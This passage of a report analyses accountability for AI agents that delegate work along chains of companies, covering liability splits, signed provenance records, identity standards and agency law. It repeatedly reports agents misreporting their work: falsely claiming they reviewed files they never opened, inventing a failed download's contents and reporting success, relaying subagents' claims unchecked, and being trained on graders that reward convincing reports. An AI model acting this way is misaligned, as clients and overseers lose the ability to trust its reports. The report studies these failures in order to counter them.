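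Yang and colleagues also traced 286 cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent acknowledged the problem. Resolving the problem took another 4.3 user messages on average and about 13 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking.

Developers of AI models now measure false claims too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an earlier card reported that Claude Fable 5 summarized coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of all its runs in the file-review test. A client can't assume that a low rate on one kind of task will hold on another.

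### Why agents overstate what they have done

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could produce false claims. Graders may reward a convincing report without checking the work, so a model that admits a gap scores worse than one that hides it. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always does what it reports. Training then doesn't teach it to value doing the work over reporting it, and the difference shows only on harder tasks.

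They didn't test either explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 94% of the runs in which they left files unread.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents cheat or make false claims more often on harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluator METR, which found more cheating on its hardest tasks. But Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where agents barely explored before reporting that they had finished. Some agents also invent a result when they can't get a real one. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*,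 describe agents that failed to download a file, made up its contents, saved them and reported success.

The cost of tokens doesn't explain all of this. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an article about Anthropic's records of its own use of Claude Mythos 5, describes the model skipping checks that cost almost nothing and presenting guesses as facts. Lawyer A in *Cork v Smith* also skipped a check that would have taken minutes. It isn't obvious that paying slightly more for careful work would have changed the outcome in either case.

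Agents can also pass on each other's false claims, much as the supervisors in that case passed on the invented rule. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In a further 1,200 runs, they either required or forbade six models to use subagents. More reviews covered every file when the models used subagents. But when a review with subagents still missed a file, the final report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

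### How errors add up over many steps

Even a low error rate matters in a long chain. If each of ten steps introduces an error 2% of the time, the chance of at least one error is

*1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%*

If a check at each step catches 80% of errors, the chance of an uncaught error falls to 0.4% per step and about 4% over ten steps. If the agents report every check but carry out only half of them, the chance over ten steps is about 11%.

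This arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent and that later agents don't correct earlier errors. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that, in practice, an agent may pass on or correct a wrong answer it receives, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. If all ten agents work on the same answer, and each has a 20% chance of correcting a wrong answer it receives, the chance that the final answer is wrong falls from 18% to about 8%, even without separate checks.

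Researchers have begun to measure which of these effects is stronger. *Estimation of Propagated Risk* cites two studies from 2025 that documented errors passing between agents through their messages. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes a single number for a whole chain, above 1 if the chain amplifies false content and below 1 if the chain reduces it.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to faulty input and used the measurements to predict how errors would spread through six arrangements of agents. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with what happened, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A statistical method that skipped the agent-by-agent measurements achieved 0.47. So judging a chain requires knowing how each agent responds to the mistakes it receives, as well as its own error rate.

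*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports the most worrying measurements. It planted an error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many other agents adopted it. In five of the six software frameworks it tested, every agent eventually did, including in setups where some agents had the job of reviewing the work. Agents may trust instructions more than a colleague's draft, so ordinary mistakes probably spread less easily. But the fall from 18% to 4% in the example depends on reviewers catching 80% of errors, and they can't catch errors they have adopted themselves.

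## What records and liability rules can do in agent chains

Suppose a client hires a consultancy, whose AI agent passes part of the job to a research firm's agent. That agent buys data from a supplier. The supplier's agent sends a foreign company's accounts to a translation service, whose agent gets a figure wrong. The mistake costs the client $10,000. Each contract lets a company recover half of its loss from the company directly below it in the chain.

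| | Pays to the company above | Recovers from the company below | Finally loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | – | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Consultancy | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Research firm | $2,500 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Data supplier | $1,250 | $625 | $625 |
| Translation service | $625 | – | $625 |

The translation service made the mistake and bears about 6% of the loss. Suppose such a mistake happens in 5% of jobs, and comparing the figure with the original accounts costs $100 and always catches it. The comparison would save the whole chain an average of $500 per job, but it would save the translation service only about $31, so the service skips it. The data supplier would also save $31 and the research firm $63. Of the four companies, only the consultancy, which would save $125, has a financial reason to pay for the comparison. The client would save $250, but like the consultancy, it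 may not know that anything was translated.

Poor records weaken the incentive further. If each company can prove only 80% of the time that the fault lies below it in the chain, the translation service's expected bill falls from $625 to about $256. Perfect records would restore it to $625, but the comparison is worth making only if the expected bill is at least $2,000. Reaching that amount would also require each contract to pass down about 67% of the loss.

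If each contract passed down the whole $10,000 loss, the translation service would have enough at stake to check. But if it is a small company with only $1,000 to lose, the comparison is worth just $50 to it. The other $9,000 then falls on the data supplier, which would save $450 by making the comparison itself. So passing down the whole loss can work even if the company at the bottom is poor, as long as a company near the mistake can pay.

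### A proposed set of rules for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposes a framework for how agents should hand work to each other, but reports no experiments.

One proposal is that the easier a result is to check, the less an agent needs to trust the agent it delegates to. Code that comes with tests can go to almost any agent, because the tests will catch most bad work. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. If a task is too vague or too expensive to check, the agent should keep splitting it until somebody can check each piece. For example, a request to find out whether a supplier is reliable might become requests for its latest accounts, its delivery record and any court judgments against it. Splitting tasks should help with checking facts, but the conclusion can still be wrong when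 every piece is right, and clients often pay mainly for the conclusion.

A neutral party would hold the client's money in escrow until the work passes a check. The worker would also put up a bond, which it could lose if the client challenged the work within a set period and won. This works well for code, but a client who can't judge a report won't know when to challenge it. A two-week challenge period would have ended before anyone exposed the fake references in Deloitte's government reports. Tomašev and colleagues would lower the worker's reputation for errors found after the deadline, but the worker would keep the money.

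They also suggest having several agents judge the work and rewarding those that agree with the majority. AI models often make the same mistakes, so this could reward agents for agreeing on a wrong judgment.

An agent can build a good reputation by accepting only easy jobs. A proposed remedy is to replace the single score with a set of signed references for particular skills. A company can also manipulate scores by creating many agent identities, and scores reflect only the errors that somebody found.

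The client in the translation example has no contract with the translation service. Under the framework, each company would answer for everything it agreed to do, including the parts it gave to others. Each agent would check the work of the agent directly below it and send a signed report up the chain. The consultancy's agent would check the research firm's own work and whether the firm had properly checked its supplier. A third party could certify that the research firm was competent to check its supplier.

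These signed reports could become as empty as the statements that subcontractors sign for government clients. One of the framework's sample reports gives a sub-task a quality score of 0.87, but the next agent can't tell from that score how it was reached.

### Accept the liability or go back to the person

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it in the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority.

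If the consultancy accepts full liability, it has $10,000 at stake instead of $2,500. Comparing the translation with the original accounts is then worth $500 to it, so it would pay for the comparison even at several times the translation service's $100. It could also refuse any translation that arrives without the original page.

Asking the person works less well if agents do it often. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without much thought. They also want to avoid shifting blame to a person who has little real control. But the rule gives companies a reason to do that, because each approval may move the risk back to the client.

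Competition is another obstacle, since an agent that skips expensive checks can charge less. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want compulsory minimum checks for work such as financial transactions and handling health data. Software standards would have to change too. Tomašev and colleagues write that under A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, the customer's agent accepts a task as complete once the worker marks it complete, and there is no standard place to attach proof. They sketch an extra field where the customer would state beforehand what evidence it requires, such as a signed log of test results.

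### What a signed record proves

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built and tested one part of such a system, a provenance record that shows which company produced an output and who passed it the job. In the translation example, it would work as follows:

1. The translation service's agent finishes the translation.
2. The company's software calculates a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint of the exact text. Changing a single character produces a different hash.
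3. The software puts the hash in a record with the company's name, the time, an expiry date, a number that can be used only once, and a reference to the data supplier's own record.
4. The translation service and the data supplier both sign this step with their secret keys. The translation service then signs the completed record.
5. After a problem, an investigator calculates the hash of the disputed text again, compares it with the record and verifies the signatures against a list of approved companies. The investigator also confirms that no record is missing from the chain.

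The company's software holds the key and fills in the record, so an agent that makes things up can't also falsify the record of what it sent. If everything matches, the investigator can prove that the translation service released exactly this text and that the data supplier authorised the step, so the translation service can't claim that the supplier changed the figure later.

Both companies have to sign because keys can be stolen. If the record needed only the translation service's signature, a thief with its key could make any company appear to have hired it. Requiring both signatures prevents this unless the thief has both keys or the two companies conspire. A company can also rewrite the records of steps that took place entirely within its own systems.

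The software rejected all 27,000 tampered records in Liu and Yu's tests. They designed the tampering themselves, so this result mainly shows that the software follows its own rules. In a separate test on three Amazon servers, all 1,000 genuine chains passed, and creating the evidence took about 4 milliseconds and verifying it about 5. With a real language model doing the work, the records lengthened the average task from 771 to 813 milliseconds. The added time is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, although the company giving out the work has to be online to sign. The tests did not involve independent companies with different systems and lawyers.

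A signature shows who released an output and who authorised the step, but not whether anyone checked the output. Although the data supplier's signature covers the hash of the translation, its software can sign without anyone comparing the translation with the accounts, so the signatures can be valid even when a figure is wrong.

The software could also sign a record each time the agent opens a document, which would come closer to recording a check. An investigator could then see whether the translation agent ever opened the original accounts, though not whether it read the right line. Liu and Yu's format has a label for individual uses of a tool, but their prototype doesn't yet identify each use. Even a list of opened documents would be better evidence than the agent's own report, since such reports often describe reviews of files the agent never opened.

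### Identity standards stop after one step

A signature is useful only if an investigator can connect it to somebody's instructions. Most online services handle permission with OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on a user's account without knowing the password. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that OAuth works well when a person authorises one agent. But as of April 2026, no protocol in use could prove which person had authorised which agent to do what at the third or fourth step of a chain. Companies also keep logs in different formats, so an investigator may be unable to match them. In a survey the paper cites, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into how their agents communicated with each other.

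An extension of OAuth can list everyone who has acted in a chain, but it doesn't reduce the permissions at each step (*Bounded Agents*, 2026). A research agent that may read all of a client's files could therefore pass the same access to a translation agent that needs only one file. Information about the job can also get lost between agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that summarises the user's request for a sub-agent, which then acts with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The action looks authorised, but nobody can trace it back to what the user asked for.

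Dantuluri and Sundi's *Delegation Without Trust* (August 2026) compared nine standards and techniques against eight requirements, including tracing each step to a person and narrowing permissions along the way. No single standard met all eight. Dantuluri and Sundi's company sells software for controlling agents, so they benefit from finding gaps, but their conclusion agrees with Otsuka and colleagues'. The July 2026 rules for MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, tie each permission to a particular server but don't record how one agent delegated to another.

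The AI AGENT Act, a US bill, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify standards for authentication between agents and online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Such standards could help a shop recognise a customer's agent, but they may do little for agents that hire each other.

### Who answers for a sub-agent?

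Agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, has dealt with a human version of this problem for centuries. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that an agent may generally appoint a sub-agent only if it reasonably believes that the principal (the person it works for) consents, or if it must act in an emergency and can't reach the principal. The agent then answers to the principal for what the sub-agent does. By analogy, the consultancy would answer to the client for the wrong figure even if it had never heard of the translation service, much as Tomašev and colleagues propose.

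Kolt uses agency law as a guide and doesn't argue that it applies directly to AI. An agent in law has to be a person or an organisation, and AI agents are not legal persons anywhere, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Their acts are attributed to their owners. When an AI agent "accepts liability", its operator has to pay.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes making an agent liable for its sub-agents' violations so that it has a reason to vet them. This would give the agent's operator a reason to choose safer sub-agents or change the agent's instructions. But the agent itself loses nothing unless its developer has trained it to care about money, and Kolt warns that such an agent could put its own finances ahead of its user's interests. He also argues that many failures of AI agents come from incompetence, which a penalty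 on the agent wouldn't fix.

Copying agency law too closely could make operators less careful, because a principal's liability depends partly on how much it controls the agent. An operator might escape liability by not controlling its AI. Kolt would instead ask which company could have prevented the harm and which can afford to repair it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly places responsibility on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk, and suggests that providers of high-risk agents may have to carry insurance or post a bond.

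In the translation example, these tests may identify different companies. The translation service could have prevented the mistake most cheaply, but the consultancy may be the only one that can pay $10,000. The client is safest if the consultancy owes the full amount and the translation service must carry enough insurance to repay the consultancy for its share.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) points out that the current debate assumes one developer, one deployer and one user. AB 316 does not settle the harder question of how to divide the loss when there are four companies below the client.

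### Are agents easier to hold to account than people?

AI agents can be easier to investigate than people. The judge in *Cork v Smith* could follow the junior solicitor's research closely because the AI chats survived, but he had to rely on the supervisors' own accounts of how they had read the letter. An agent's operator can automatically log every instruction, document and message. The log can also show which model the operator used and how many tokens it bought, two choices that Sreenivas and Larson assume the client can't see.

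Investigators can also give an agent the same task a hundred times, which is impossible with a solicitor. The agent's answers will vary, so the repeated runs give an error rate rather than an exact replay of what went wrong. Because software checks are cheap, a client can sample every delivery instead of one report in thirteen.

Even full logs don't always reveal the cause of a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested several methods for finding the cause and found that they identified the responsible agent much more reliably than the exact step. In one set of logs, one simple method identified the right agent in 53% of cases but the right step in only 19%. *CoLFA* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. Judging whether a step was wrong requires knowing the agent's instructions and inputs, which may be in other agents' records.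 If those agents belong to other companies, the investigator also needs permission to see the records. Identifying the right agent may be enough to decide who pays, but a company that claims it took reasonable care will dispute which step went wrong.

Damages may be harder to collect when AI agents make the mistakes than when people do, because copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose an operator handles 10,000 jobs a month and makes $5 on each, or $50,000 in total. If one job in 1,000 goes wrong and costs the client $2,000, the operator owes $20,000 and can pay. If a faulty update makes one job in 20 go wrong for a month, the operator owes $1 million. It goes bankrupt and its clients bear most of the loss, however good the records are. A careless person usually works slowly enough for somebody to notice before the damage gets that large.

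Agents also serve several parties at once. A translation agent may run on one company's model and another's servers while following a third's instructions, and each company can blame the others. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with the parties behind an agent other than its user, but favors adapting the law over abandoning it.

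Agents are probably easier to hold to account than people when one solvent company runs the whole chain and keeps the logs. For now, they are probably harder to hold to account when the chain crosses several companies, because missing standards and a lack of money make each other worse.

### Buying forty chairs

Suppose a café owner asks a shopping agent to buy 40 chairs with a fire-safety certificate for at most $8,000. The shopping agent hires a sourcing agent from a second company, which hires a certificate-checking agent from a third. The certificate-checking agent reports that everything is in order without opening the certificate, which covers a different model of chair.

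Under the agency-law approach, the shopping agent needs the owner's consent before it hires anyone, and it needs authority to pay. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's payment protocol, AP2, handles payment authority with a signed mandate tied to the particular transaction and returns a receipt. The mandate can block a $9,000 payment, but it can't prevent the agent from spending $8,000 on the wrong chairs.

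The shopping agent then splits the job into parts it can check: the price, the delivery date and whether the certificate covers the exact model. It leaves the look of the chairs to the owner. The sourcing agent gets paid only after delivering the signed records and the certificate with the model number marked. Reading the certificate costs the shopping agent a few cents and lets it catch the mistake. It would buy the wrong chairs if it only verified the signatures, because all of them are valid.

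The shopping agent reaches a firebreak before it pays. Suppose the chairs have a 2% chance of being wrong, reading the certificate cuts that chance to 0.2%, and the operator charges $10 for the purchase.

| | Chairs can't be returned | Chairs can be returned for $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability if nobody reads the certificate | $160 | $6 |
| Expected liability if the agent reads it | $16 | $0.60 |
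| What the operator does for a $10 fee | Sends the decision back to the owner | Accepts liability and has the agent read the certificate |

The rule works well when the owner can return the chairs. When the purchase is final, the decision goes back to the owner, who may know nothing about fire certificates. The operator would accept the liability for a $30 fee, which may be a fair price.

If the operator accepts liability and its agent does not check the certificate, the owner can claim $8,000 from the operator. The records prove that the certificate company sent the false report and that the sourcing company had authorised the job. If each contract passes down the whole loss but the certificate company can pay only $500, the sourcing company bears the other $7,500, so it has a strong reason to open the next certificate itself. But if the shopping agent had attached the certificate and asked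 the owner to approve a final purchase, its operator could argue that the owner had accepted the risk.
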